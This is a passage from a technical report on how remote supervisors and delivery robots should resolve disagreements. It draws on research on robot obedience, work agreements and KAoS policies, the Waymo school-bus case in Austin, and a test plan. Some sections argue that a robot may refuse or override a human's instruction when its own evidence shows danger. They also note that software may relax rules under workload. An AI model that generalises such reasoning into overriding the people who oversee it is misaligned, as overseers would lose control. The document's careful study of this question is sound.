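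Under an agreement rule, the robot does only what it and the supervisor both accept. The rule best suits rare actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as driving onto the road to get around a building site. The company has to decide what the robot does until both sides agree. If the robot stands still, the agreement rule gives the same result as the caution rule for any choice between going and stopping.

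| Disagreement | Human prevails | Robot may refuse | More cautious choice | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor says go; robot detects a real child | Goes, and may hit the child | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Supervisor says go; robot mistakes a plastic bag for a child | Goes, correctly | Stays needlessly | Stays needlessly | Stays needlessly |
| Supervisor sees wet concrete and says stop; robot detects nothing wrong | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
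| Robot wants to stop in the road; supervisor wants it to leave the road | Leaves | Stays, if it judges moving unsafe | Unclear | Stays |

None of these rules gets both of the first two rows right, because the robot has the same evidence in each. The choice of rule depends on how often the supervisor and the robot are each wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### When obedience loses value

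In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out what a robot's owner gives up if the robot always obeys. They say a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their model, the human and the robot want the same thing, but only the human knows exactly what that is. Each action has features that the robot can observe. For a delivery robot, these might include the time a route takes and how close it comes to pedestrians. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features:

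value = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The φs are the features, and the θs are the weights, which only the human knows. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot uses all the orders so far to decide whether to carry it out. The human usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that the human orders an action is proportional to e^(value/β). If β is close to zero, the human almost always orders the best action, and if β is very large, the orders are random.

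Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the average value of what the robot does minus the average value of what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the human's orders.

A robot can instead treat each order as evidence about the weights, estimate them, and choose the action that looks best. Obeying is always one of its options, so if it calculates correctly, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually does better because it learns to recognise some of them. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the human always gives the best order.

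Suppose a supervisor has routed a robot around a school at closing time on 20 afternoons, and on the 21st orders it past the school gate. The robot might infer that the supervisor clicked on the wrong street.

The supervisor may also have known that the school was closed that day. If the robot's model has no feature for school holidays, the robot will treat a good order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found this problem in simulations with ten possible actions per round. Robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did less harm. They made the robot more obedient than one with exactly the right features, but it still eventually did better than a robot that always obeyed.

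Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation). Meanwhile, it checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself, using a model that had learned from a single order. With the estimation method they recommend, its choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the model probably lacks something important, and the robot keeps obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

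In the model, both sides see the same scene, and the robot is unsure only about what the human wants. This leaves out a common kind of disagreement on the street. A supervisor who orders a robot into the path of a cyclist wants to avoid a collision but hasn't seen the cyclist. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether a company's robots should refuse that order. It is still useful to treat an instruction as evidence that can be wrong, both about what the human wants and about the scene.

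### Resolving a disagreement before a deadline

If there is time, the robot can explain its objection and let the supervisor reconsider. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) worked out when this is worth the delay. Earlier methods for passing decisions between people and software, including the one Tambe helped develop for the Friday assistants, treated the human's decision as final. But in disaster simulations, a human commander's advice had sometimes made a team of fire engines perform worse. The commander could see the whole city but not what each engine was facing.

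Their method adds a check between making a decision and carrying it out:

1. Whoever has control, the human or the team of software agents, either makes the decision or transfers it to the other side.
2. The other side can object. The agents object to a human decision only if they expect it to make the team do substantially worse.
3. If there is an objection, the team either carries out the disputed decision anyway or tries to resolve the disagreement first.
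4. The decision is worth something only if the team finishes carrying it out before the deadline.

Each step takes an uncertain amount of time, so the best choice depends on how many seconds remain. In one test, resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A decision by the agents saved 6 buildings if the human agreed with it and 5 if it was still in dispute. Trying to resolve the dispute therefore makes sense only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or 83 percent, which requires just under 14 seconds. In the model of Schurr and colleagues, which also allows time for carrying out the decision, the limit was 14.8 seconds. With less time than that, the team should act on the disputed decision.

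Schurr and colleagues tested the method on six simulated fire engines with a simulated human commander. The fires would spread out of control after 8.7 seconds, and half of the agents' objections were useful. Over 50 runs per setting, the method saved more buildings on average than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, because more attempts missed the deadline.

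No real people took part, and the method does not specify how the supervisor and robot would resolve a disagreement. A supervisor who sees only "Instruction refused" will probably take much longer to reconsider than one who sees "Cyclist from the left, 3 seconds away".

Unlike fire engines, delivery robots can also usually stop instead of carrying out a disputed instruction. The calculation matters more when stopping is harmful, for example in the middle of a road.

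Once one agent starts to resolve a disagreement, the method keeps the others from starting their own attempts, which would be useful for any team. A supervisor who sends all six robots down a flooded street should receive one objection rather than six.

### Disagreeing with a scheduler

The supervisor can also disagree with software that plans for the whole team, such as a scheduler that keeps reassigning deliveries. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared three rates of replanning to see how they affected the performance and workload of a person supervising several different unmanned vehicles. They started from the concern that people have to work closely with automation because it is brittle, but that doing so could overload them.

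Every new plan is another chance to disagree. Suppose the delivery supervisor needs 10 seconds to compare a new schedule with the old one. A new schedule every 30 seconds would take up a third of their time, while one every five minutes would take about 3 percent. The supervisor already spends 56 percent of their time on stopped robots, so the faster rate would leave only about 11 percent for everything else. All these figures are illustrative. At that rate, the supervisor would be tempted to accept every schedule unread or to ignore them all.

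Giving the supervisor final approval doesn't help much if there are more plans than they can read. The scheduler should propose a change only when the new plan is clearly better, or when the old one can no longer be carried out because a robot has broken down.

### The school bus in Austin

A robotaxi in Austin, Texas, first made the safe choice, then drove on because a remote human gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

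At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. In Texas, drivers must stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

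These findings are preliminary, and they don't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. Delayed video, a possibility raised in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), seems an unlikely cause. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 0.15 seconds for its US centres, and the bus's stop arms were out throughout the exchange. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly.

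Waymo's cars had already passed school buses because of a precedence rule in their own software. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars were supposed to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software update in autumn 2025, the software in some cars that had stopped for a bus wrongly detected that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they drove on to get out of the way.

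Waymo finished updating the affected cars by 17 November 2025 so that they no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. In January, the car did stop, and it moved only after the agent's answer removed its reason for staying. Even after the update, a wrong answer from a person could still make the car move.

### The investigations in late 2026

The NTSB investigation was still open in September 2026. In November, NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

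Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that the new inquiry replaces NHTSA's earlier one and is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't catch every violation. The first incident in Waymo's recall report, which the company found through its own monitoring, hadn't led to a citation.

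The school district and Waymo also disagreed about how cautious to be. According to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), the district asked Waymo in 2025 to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. A caution rule between the two organisations would have kept the cars away from schools at those times, but it would also have made service there worse.

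### What the companies promise

Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also says the Austin case casts doubt on those claims. The companies' letters differ from one another more than the office's summary suggests.

Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks act on a supervisor's suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so. Nuro similarly says its system is designed to override remote inputs that could create a safety risk.

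May Mobility and Motional come closer to requiring that the person and the vehicle agree. May Mobility's remote staff can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes, and the vehicle's software must validate and approve any suggestion. Motional's cars usually send a proposed plan with a request for help. The remote agent approves it or suggests another, and the car checks its surroundings again before carrying out the chosen plan.

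Tesla's letter calls its limits on remote commands a "safety envelope". The letter contains no promise that a car will reject bad advice, although Tesla may have made one in later correspondence with the senator's office.

Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it checks this in every software release. In its example, a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. This protection works when the car can detect the danger itself.

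In Austin, the agent gave the car a false fact, whereas Waymo's example concerns a dangerous path. If the car treats the bus's signals as off, passing the bus no longer seems unsafe, so the car has no reason to refuse. Waymo also says its cars can refuse any guidance they deem unsafe, but this depends on the car detecting that something is wrong with the guidance. The Austin case shows that checking suggested paths isn't enough if the car treats the agent's answers about the scene as true. It doesn't prove that Waymo's cars follow path suggestions they recognise as unsafe.

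### How much a "No" should count

The car could instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own. Suppose the car estimates an 80 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5 percent of the time, whether or not the signals are active. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the real ones.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is:

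(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

The agent's answer reduces the probability that the bus is active from 80 to 17 percent. But if passing an active bus carries a penalty of 100 and waiting carries a penalty of 1, driving on has an expected penalty of about 17. The car should therefore wait, even though the agent is probably right.

With these costs, the car should drive on only if the chance of active signals is below 1 percent. A single "No" would be enough only if agents were wrong less than about once in 400 answers, or if the car's own initial estimate were below 16 percent. A second agent's "No" would reduce the chance to 1.1 percent, still slightly too high. This figure assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both are looking at the same blurred picture.

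Waiting also causes needless stops. In 1,000 such encounters, the agent would answer "No" 230 times. If the car drove on each time, it would illegally pass 40 active buses, for a total penalty of 4,000. Waiting each time would avoid those passes and reduce the total penalty to 230, but 190 of the stops would be needless, or nearly five for every illegal pass avoided. Driving on would be better only if passing an active bus were less than about six times as bad as waiting.

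The car shouldn't ask the agent that question if it will wait whatever the answer is. In this example, one answer can change the car's decision only if its own estimate is between about 0.05 and 16 percent. Above that range, the car should look for better evidence. It could watch the lights for a few more seconds, or ask the agent to mark the stop arm in the picture, which might prevent some hasty answers. It can also stay until the bus leaves.

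### Permissions that reduce caution

A robot should probably treat instructions differently depending on whether they make it more or less cautious. If the supervisor says "stop" or reports that a bus's stop signals are on, the robot can usually act on this immediately, because a mistake would only cause a needless wait. If the supervisor says "go" or reports that the signals are off, a mistake could hurt someone, so the robot should act on this only if the supervisor's answer is reliable enough to outweigh the robot's own evidence of danger.

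For the delivery team, the supervisor's "stop" could therefore always take effect on the pavement. A "go" would take effect unless the robot detected a serious danger, such as a moving vehicle in its path. In that case, the robot would stay where it was and show the supervisor what it had detected. Stopping on a road can be less safe than continuing, so "stop" should mean "get to the nearest safe place and wait there" when the robot is on one.

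The company also needs a way to end needless stops, since a robot that has mistaken a poster for a child could wait forever. The supervisor could send the robot by another route or ask a colleague to check a different camera view. If these fail, someone could go to the robot. Letting the supervisor override the robot after a second look is reasonable when the worst outcome is a scratched wheel, but not when the robot may have detected a person.

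Waiting can also do more harm than a single wait would suggest when many robots stop at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, or when a robot is blocking something important. This may change what the robot should do. For example, a robot on a wheelchair ramp could move a metre to the side without accepting the supervisor's order to cross the road.

To use any of these calculations, the company needs to know how often its supervisors are wrong. It can measure this in the same simulated shifts that test for careless approvals. It should measure each kind of error separately, because wrongly saying signals are off is much worse than wrongly saying they are on.

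### Instructions that conflict with each other

Sometimes the supervisor and each robot agree, but the supervisor's own instructions conflict. Myers and Morley studied this in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (2002), using a simulated disaster relief team in which software agents controlled trucks and helicopters. The supervisor gave the agents standing instructions, such as "take on any medical emergency involving more than five people."

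Instructions can conflict in several ways. In a direct conflict, they contradict each other, for example by telling an agent both to carry out a plan and not to. This is easy to detect. In an indirect conflict, each plan is fine by itself, but the plans interfere with each other, perhaps because they need the same resource. In a situated conflict, current circumstances prevent an agent from following an instruction. For example, if a large medical emergency comes in when every vehicle is busy, the agent can't take it on, but its instructions also forbid ignoring it, so under a strict reading it has no permitted response.

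Myers and Morley propose a method that ranks possible plans by how well they fit the supervisor's instructions and drops an instruction if necessary. The method can also change what an agent is already doing, which could free a vehicle for an emergency. Myers and Morley deal mainly with direct conflicts, because indirect ones are generally hard to detect in advance.

Two delivery robots can easily get into an indirect conflict. Suppose scaffolding narrows the pavement so that only one robot fits through. The supervisor tells robot two to go through eastwards and, half a minute later, tells robot five to go through westwards. Each robot sees a clear path and accepts the instruction, and they meet in the middle. If both then follow a caution rule and wait for the other to move, they stay stuck there.

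None of the four precedence rules prevents this, because they compare the supervisor's judgment with one robot's at a time. The software has to compare the instructions with each other before sending them. One simple way is to have robots reserve narrow passages and waiting places. If robot two has reserved the gap under the scaffolding, the software holds robot five's instruction and prompts the supervisor to choose which robot goes first. If nobody answers, robot two keeps its reservation.

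The team also needs a fixed rule for which robot gives way when two are already blocking each other. For example, the robot with the shorter way back could reverse if its path is clear. When several supervisors share the robots, the two instructions may come from different people who don't know about each other's instructions. The software should then show both supervisors the conflict and name one of them to settle it. Otherwise, each may wait for the other to act.

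## Writing the rules as an agreement and changing them during work

A rule about which robot reverses out of a narrow passage helps only if both robots and every supervisor have the same version of it. By now the delivery company has many such rules. Some may be in a staff handbook, some in the robots' software, and some only in a supervisor's memory. A work agreement puts them in one record that people can read and software can check.

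Air traffic control centres have long used similar agreements. They sign letters of agreement with their neighbours about how aircraft pass from one to the other, so that controllers don't have to negotiate every handover. Los Angeles and Tijuana, for example, signed one in 1990.

### What an agreement contains

For each task, the agreement should state who decides, under what conditions, and within what time limits. It should also state what the decision-maker must report and who may change the rule. For example, the rule for entering the roadway might require the supervisor's approval, make that approval expire after 30 seconds, and allow only a safety manager to remove the approval requirement.

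Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, looked for the smallest set of concepts that software needs to handle such entries. They settled on six. Suppose a delivery robot has to tell the supervisor whenever it has stood on a wheelchair ramp for 20 seconds:

- The **debtor** is whoever owes the action, here the robot.
- The **creditor** is whoever it is owed to, here the supervisor.
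- The **antecedent** is the condition that triggers it, 20 seconds on a ramp.
- The **consequent** is what the debtor must then do, which is send a message.
- The **lifespan** is how long the agreement lasts, perhaps until the end of the shift.
- The **acceptance** records whether the parties have agreed to it.

A rule's lifespan and the record of its acceptance are easy to leave out. A temporary rule for a street market can still be in force a month later if it has no lifespan. Without a record of acceptance, the supervisor's screen may show a new rule that one robot never received.

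An agreement also has to state explicitly who has authority, because a description of who works with whom can hide this. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues diagrammed how a lone airline pilot, a dispatcher on the ground and their software would cooperate. The same basic diagram worked for a fuel leak and a thunderstorm. They then tried a case in which the pilot turns towards the White House, and the software warns the pilot, locks them out and corrects the course. The diagram showed this major shift in authority only as a slightly different line between pilot and software. Shively and colleagues concluded that the diagrams probably needed authority as a separate element.

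### How software enforces it

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, describe KAoS, a system that stores rules as machine-readable policies. Every policy is either an authorization, about what a robot may do, or an obligation, about what it must do. Each can be positive or negative, and a negative obligation waives a duty. The delivery team could have one of each:

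| | Authorization | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | May pass obstacles on the pavement | Must report any stop longer than 60 seconds |
| Negative | May not enter the roadway without approval | Need not report a stop at a red light |

The waiver for red lights contradicts the general duty to report long stops. KAoS can resolve a conflict like this by giving the more specific policy a higher priority, and it warns the person adding a policy if it can't.

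Before a robot acts, a layer of software around it looks for a policy that covers the action in the current circumstances and blocks the action if it isn't allowed. The layer also detects when an obligation applies. The policies are separate from the robot's own program, so people can change them through menus while the robots are working. Johnson and colleagues point out that critical limits are otherwise often written into a robot's code, where only its developer can understand them.

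Software can enforce the rules reliably only if the robot's information is accurate. If the map marks a cycle lane as pavement, the software won't apply the policy about roadways there. Software also has much less control over the supervisor than over the robots. It can block a robot, but if the agreement requires the supervisor to answer within a minute and they don't, it can only sound an alert and start the safe fallback.

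### What people have built and tested

KAoS has had the most realistic trial, in which two people and five robots searched a cluttered Navy pier for someone playing an intruder. The commander divided the team into two groups by voice and appointed their leaders, one of whom was a robot. When the other leader, a person, tried to use a robot from outside his group, the software blocked him because he had no authority over that robot. He had to ask the commander, who moved the robot into his group, and they then caught the intruder.

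The policies worked on real robots and stopped an unauthorised order. But the test had no comparison team without policies and didn't measure workload. The refusal also caused a delay during which a real intruder could have escaped. A delivery company would want a quick way to lend a robot to the operator at the next desk.

IMPACT, a US military research project meant to let a few people control several teams of unmanned vehicles, used agreements between people and scheduling software. A program called the Task Manager monitored the control station's chat messages for signs of new tasks and assigned each task to a person, a software assistant or both. Working agreements set how much authority the program had over these assignments, and people could change an assignment by hand.

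The argument for the agreements was that people would trust the software more if they could predict its actions, and that they could contribute knowledge it lacked. This is plausible, but it was not a finding. In 2016 the Task Manager was a prototype with only some of its planned functions.

Mioch and colleagues built their six-part model into the software of TRADR, a project on robots for disaster response. They report that the robot adapted its behaviour as intended and that the tests led them to refine the model. The tests checked whether the software works, but didn't measure whether agreements help a team rescue people faster or give the person in charge less to do.

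*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) presents agreements for situations in which a change in the weather endangers firefighters. The agreements specify whom the software should involve, what kind of notification it should send, and whether a task should pass from a human to a robot. Eleven researchers and 13 professional firefighters took part in the study, which used a focus group, interviews and ratings of the design, along with a computer simulation.

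Leijnse concludes that agreements tailored to each user would probably improve team performance significantly. This prediction is based largely on experts' opinions of the design, which nobody had used to fight a fire. The firefighters' opinions are still useful because they know which notifications they would ignore.

### Changes made by the supervisor

The supervisor often learns about a problem first, perhaps from a phone call about a burst pipe. On the pier, the commander told the group leaders by voice to report when their groups were in position, and the software turned this into a temporary obligation. Speaking is quick, and the commander didn't have to watch the groups while they moved into position.

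This is an instruction rather than a negotiation, since the leaders had no counter-offer to make. A language model could handle much freer conversations, but everyday sentences leave out most of what an agreement needs. "Let them go round the van" doesn't specify which robots may do so, whether they may use the road, or when the permission ends. The software should fill in these details cautiously and show the result before it takes effect, for example "Robots two and five, pavement side only, until 3 p.m."

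The supervisor also shouldn't be able to change every rule. A tired supervisor with a long queue has a strong reason to drop the approval requirement for road entries. Only someone who isn't working through that queue, such as the safety manager, should be able to remove it.

### Changes the software proposes

Suppose something blocks the pavement on Mill Street, and the supervisor has approved the same detour through an office courtyard for five robots in a row. The software could propose a standing permission. Considering it properly takes the supervisor 60 seconds, and each request it avoids would have taken 30. Robots reach the blockage every ten minutes. (These numbers are illustrative.)

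If a van will block the way for another 15 minutes, the permission avoids one or two requests and saves about 45 seconds, which is less time than it took to consider. If roadworks will block the way for four more hours, it avoids 24 requests and saves 12 minutes. The software should therefore estimate how long the cause of the requests will last before it proposes anything, and hold the proposal until the queue is empty. It should also make one proposal for the whole team, because six robots negotiating separately would take six minutes.

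Repeated approval is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the supervisor may be approving requests without checking them. A standing permission would then formalize a careless habit. The software could count only approvals given after the supervisor checked the camera view.

In Leijnse's design, people and software agree in advance on what should happen when the weather worsens, so that they don't have to bargain at a bad moment. During the shift, the software only has to recognise the condition and apply the agreed response.

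### Changes the software makes by itself

If the supervisor is too busy even to read a proposal, the software could change the rules alone. Giele, Mioch and colleagues designed a model for this in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-Robot Teams* (2015). It reassigns tasks according to the human's cognitive task load and the burden that switching to a new arrangement puts on the team. They set it up for urban search and rescue as a first validation.

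Some evidence suggests that people accept this kind of help. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) ran experiments aimed at manufacturing. A robot did better than a human worker at all or part of task allocation, and people preferred to cede that authority to it. The result doesn't carry over to letting software decide when a robot may enter a road, because deciding who fetches which part is a scheduling problem with a measurable answer.

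Workload is a dangerous trigger for that second kind of decision. Suppose heavy rain halves the delivery robots' neglect time, from 270 to 135 seconds. By the earlier queueing model, the supervisor is then busy 85 percent of the time instead of 56, and a stopped robot waits 48 seconds instead of 22 (illustrative figures). Software that responds only to workload might stop requiring approval for road entries, which would shorten the queue immediately. But the rain also blurs the cameras and lengthens every car's braking distance, so the software would remove the approval when road entries are more dangerous.

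Parking some of the robots, as in the earlier snow example, would shorten the queue without relaxing any rule.

It seems reasonable to let software tighten the rules by itself but have a person decide when to relax them. But requiring more approvals lengthens the supervisor's queue, which can cause problems, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Forbidding an action or parking a robot makes the team more cautious without needing the supervisor's input.

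KAoS has an add-on, Kaa, that can adjust a robot's autonomy automatically or semi-automatically. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that must detect motion but whose camera has failed. A companion program might suggest using sonar or passing the duty to another robot. Kaa compares the costs and benefits of the options, which also include suspending the duty, and picks one.

If a delivery robot has to check behind itself before reversing, suspending that duty could be disastrous, but a slightly wrong cost estimate could make suspension look like the best choice. Kaa's adjustments have to be consistent with policy, so the company can at least write a policy that prevents Kaa from adjusting certain duties.

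### Rules that shift unnoticed

When software or a colleague changes a rule, the supervisor may keep following the old one, which causes the same confusion as mixing consent and exception rules. Several small changes are worse than one large one, because each seems too minor to announce and nobody has reviewed their combined effect.

Changes to the rules are harder to control when the software learns. IMPACT's Task Manager was intended to learn from what people did, including how they corrected its mistakes. This saves people from having to foresee every task. But if the software behaves differently after a correction, the written agreement stays the same, so people can't look up what changed. A company could require the software to propose learned changes before applying them.

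The information also needs to be easy to reach on the screen. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer) describes a display that summarised the priority, assignment and completion of tasks for several people controlling unmanned vehicles. An evaluation found that important details were too hard to reach because operators had to open each task to see them, so the redesign moved those details to the top level.

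For the delivery supervisor, the top level should list only the rules that differ from the standard agreement, along with who changed each one and when the change ends. If the list is usually empty, a new entry is easy to notice. The next supervisor should also see this list first when their shift starts.

### Switching back and forth

A rule that depends on workload can also change the workload enough to reverse itself. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the software lets robots change streets without announcing it whenever the supervisor is busy more than 70 percent of the time, and restores the announcements below 70 percent. The supervisor is busy 75 percent of the time with announcements and 55 percent without them. The software drops the announcements, workload falls to 55 percent, the software restores them, and workload climbs back to 75 percent. This cycle can repeat for hours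 even though nothing on the street has changed.

The usual remedy is two thresholds, and the lower one must be below the workload that the relaxed rule produces. Here, restoring announcements at 60 percent would still cause endless switching, but restoring them at 50 percent would not, because workload falls that low only when the streets are quieter.

Giele and colleagues' switching cost is also a reason to set a minimum duration for rule changes. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to take in a new rule, and the rule saves them 5 seconds a minute, it has to last more than six minutes to be worth introducing. Safety restrictions need an exception, because a robot has to stay off a road that may be flooded even if the restriction turns out to last only a few minutes.

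### Adjusting a share of control

Some systems have no written rules to change. They adjust a number that determines how much of each movement comes from the machine. A recent example is Bi-CAST, a system for steering a 4-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of branching blood vessels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, describe how an operator uses both hands to move two magnets that pull the robot along. For each magnet:

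command = α × software's command + (1 − α) × operator's command

A neural network sets α for each hand using the microscope image, the distance to the vessel walls and how hard the operator is gripping. A firm grip signals that the operator wants more control. Training penalised abrupt changes in α, and the system averages several overlapping predictions, so control shifts gradually.

Eight people steered the robot along three routes. Bi-CAST reduced collisions by up to 76.6 percent and workload (NASA-TLX) by up to 44.4 percent compared with fixed shares and abrupt switching. These are the best cases from a small study, but the reductions are large, and smooth blending seems to suit a task in which the person and the robot are both always steering.

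Wang and colleagues cap α at 0.9 so that the operator always keeps at least 10 percent of control, but the software can still outweigh the operator. At the cap, if the software commands a magnet to move 1 millimetre to the right and the operator pushes 1 millimetre to the left, the magnet moves 0.8 millimetres to the right. The operator would have to push nine times as far as the software to hold it still. Gripping harder should lower α, but that depends on what the network has learned, and the formula does not guarantee the operator an override.

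The operator may also find it hard to tell how much control they have. The handles push back near a vessel wall and pull gently towards the software's planned path, but the pull weakens as α rises and the software gains control. At the cap on α, the pull is a tenth of its full strength.

Wang and colleagues call this process negotiation, which it is only in the loose sense that each side influences the result. Neither side makes an offer that the other can refuse, and the process leaves no record of what they settled on. With α at 0.63, nobody could tell afterwards which side decided to take the left branch.

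Giving the supervisor and the robot each a share of control also makes sense only when their commands can be averaged. If the supervisor wants a delivery robot to pass a van on the left and the robot prefers the right, the averaged command steers it into the van. Approval to enter the road can't be averaged either, since it is either given or withheld. The delivery team therefore needs explicit rules for its decisions, though blending could still help in the rare cases when the supervisor steers a robot through a tight gap by hand.

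### A sample agreement

A short agreement for the six delivery robots might look like this. The numbers in it and in the change that follows are illustrative.

| Task | Who decides | Conditions and time limits | What to report | Who may change it during a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an obstacle on the pavement | Robot | Leaves 1.2 metres for pedestrians, or else asks | Log entry | Supervisor may require approval |
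| Take another street | Robot, unless the supervisor objects | Gives 60 seconds' notice | Message with the new route | Supervisor may require approval |
| Enter the roadway | Supervisor approves the robot's proposal | Approval lasts 30 seconds; robot stays if it detects a vehicle; without an answer, it waits clear of ramps | Request shows the whole path | Supervisor or software may forbid it; only the safety manager may drop the approval |
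| Release an order when the code fails | Supervisor | After 5 minutes without an answer, robot returns to the shop with the order locked | Supervisor notes the reason | Nobody |
| Drive a robot by hand | Supervisor | Robot has stopped, and the screen confirms who has control | Start and end times | Nobody |

In heavy rain, one entry changes: no robot may enter the roadway. The supervisor's camera view is too blurred to check a proposal, so approval would be a formality. In Mioch and colleagues' terms, the change looks like this:

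- **Debtor and creditor:** All six robots owe this to the supervisor.
- **Antecedent:** The local weather station has measured rain above 8 millimetres an hour for five minutes, or the supervisor has pressed the rain button.
- **Consequent:** No robot starts to enter the roadway, and unused approvals lapse. A robot already on the road continues to the nearest pavement it can safely reach.
- **Lifespan:** The change lasts until the supervisor ends it, which the software allows only after 15 minutes below 4 millimetres an hour.
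- **Acceptance:** The supervisor accepts the change at the start of the shift, before any rain falls. Each robot confirms when it has received it.

The change stays in force after the shift ends, and the next supervisor takes it over along with the robots. If it expired with the shift, the robots would regain access to the road in the middle of a storm without anyone deciding they should.

A robot that has lost its connection won't receive the change. But it also can't get a new approval, and any approval it already holds expires within 30 seconds, so the ordinary rule keeps it off the road.

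The supervisor gets one message: "Heavy rain. No road entries. Robot three is waiting behind a van." Under the second entry, robot three can still propose another street. If there is no other route, the supervisor has to either let the customer wait or send someone out in the rain to collect the food.

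## Testing the arrangement and meeting legal requirements

The company has to test whether a supervisor will notice the message about heavy rain while three robots are waiting for help, because it can't tell this from the sample agreement. The tests start in a simulator and then move to a few robots on the street. The company also has to check the law, because some authorities limit how many vehicles one person may oversee, however well the tests go.

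### Six situations to test

The times and thresholds in this plan are examples. The company should set its own before the first test, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to choose thresholds the team has already met.

| Test | What to do | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | Replay the busiest hours of a real week over five four-hour shifts | How long robots wait | More than 5 percent of requests wait over two minutes |
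| Many requests together | Stop all six robots within a minute, one of them in front of an ambulance | Time until the supervisor turns to that robot | More than 30 seconds, or any robot enters the road without approval |
| Lost connection | Cut the link while a robot waits for an answer, while it follows one, and while the supervisor drives it | Where the robot stops, and how far it travels on old driving commands | It stops in the road when it could have left safely, or travels more than a metre before braking |
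| Wrong human answer | Give the robot an unsafe path or a false fact about the scene | Share of wrong answers that lead to a dangerous action | One dangerous action in 299 trials |
| Long quiet period | Send no requests for two hours, then an urgent one | Time to a correct answer, compared with the same person's time on a busy shift | No correct answer within a minute |
| Rule changed in mid-shift | Start the rain rule while one robot holds an unused approval and another is offline | Later road entries, and what the supervisor says when asked which rule applies | A road entry that begins over 30 seconds after the change, or a wrong answer from the supervisor |

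The limit for normal load comes from the earlier queueing model, which predicts that about 3 percent of requests will wait more than two minutes when one person supervises six robots. If the share is much higher, the robots need more help, or the supervisor needs more time, than the company assumed.

The connection test should also delay the signal in each direction separately, without cutting the link. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from Motional's cars to a remote agent but 80 milliseconds to travel back. May Mobility's worst one-way delay is half a second. With that delay, a supervisor driving a delivery robot at walking pace would see it about 70 centimetres behind its real position.

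The wrong answers need to include false facts as well as unsafe paths, because a false fact led the Waymo car in Austin to pass the school bus. This test checks the robot's software, so the company can run thousands of trials without a supervisor.

The quiet period should last as long as the longest stretch supervisors work without a break. May Mobility's letter to Senator Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks.

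The company should also repeat the burst of requests over a poor connection, because the San Francisco blackout affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

### How many trials are enough

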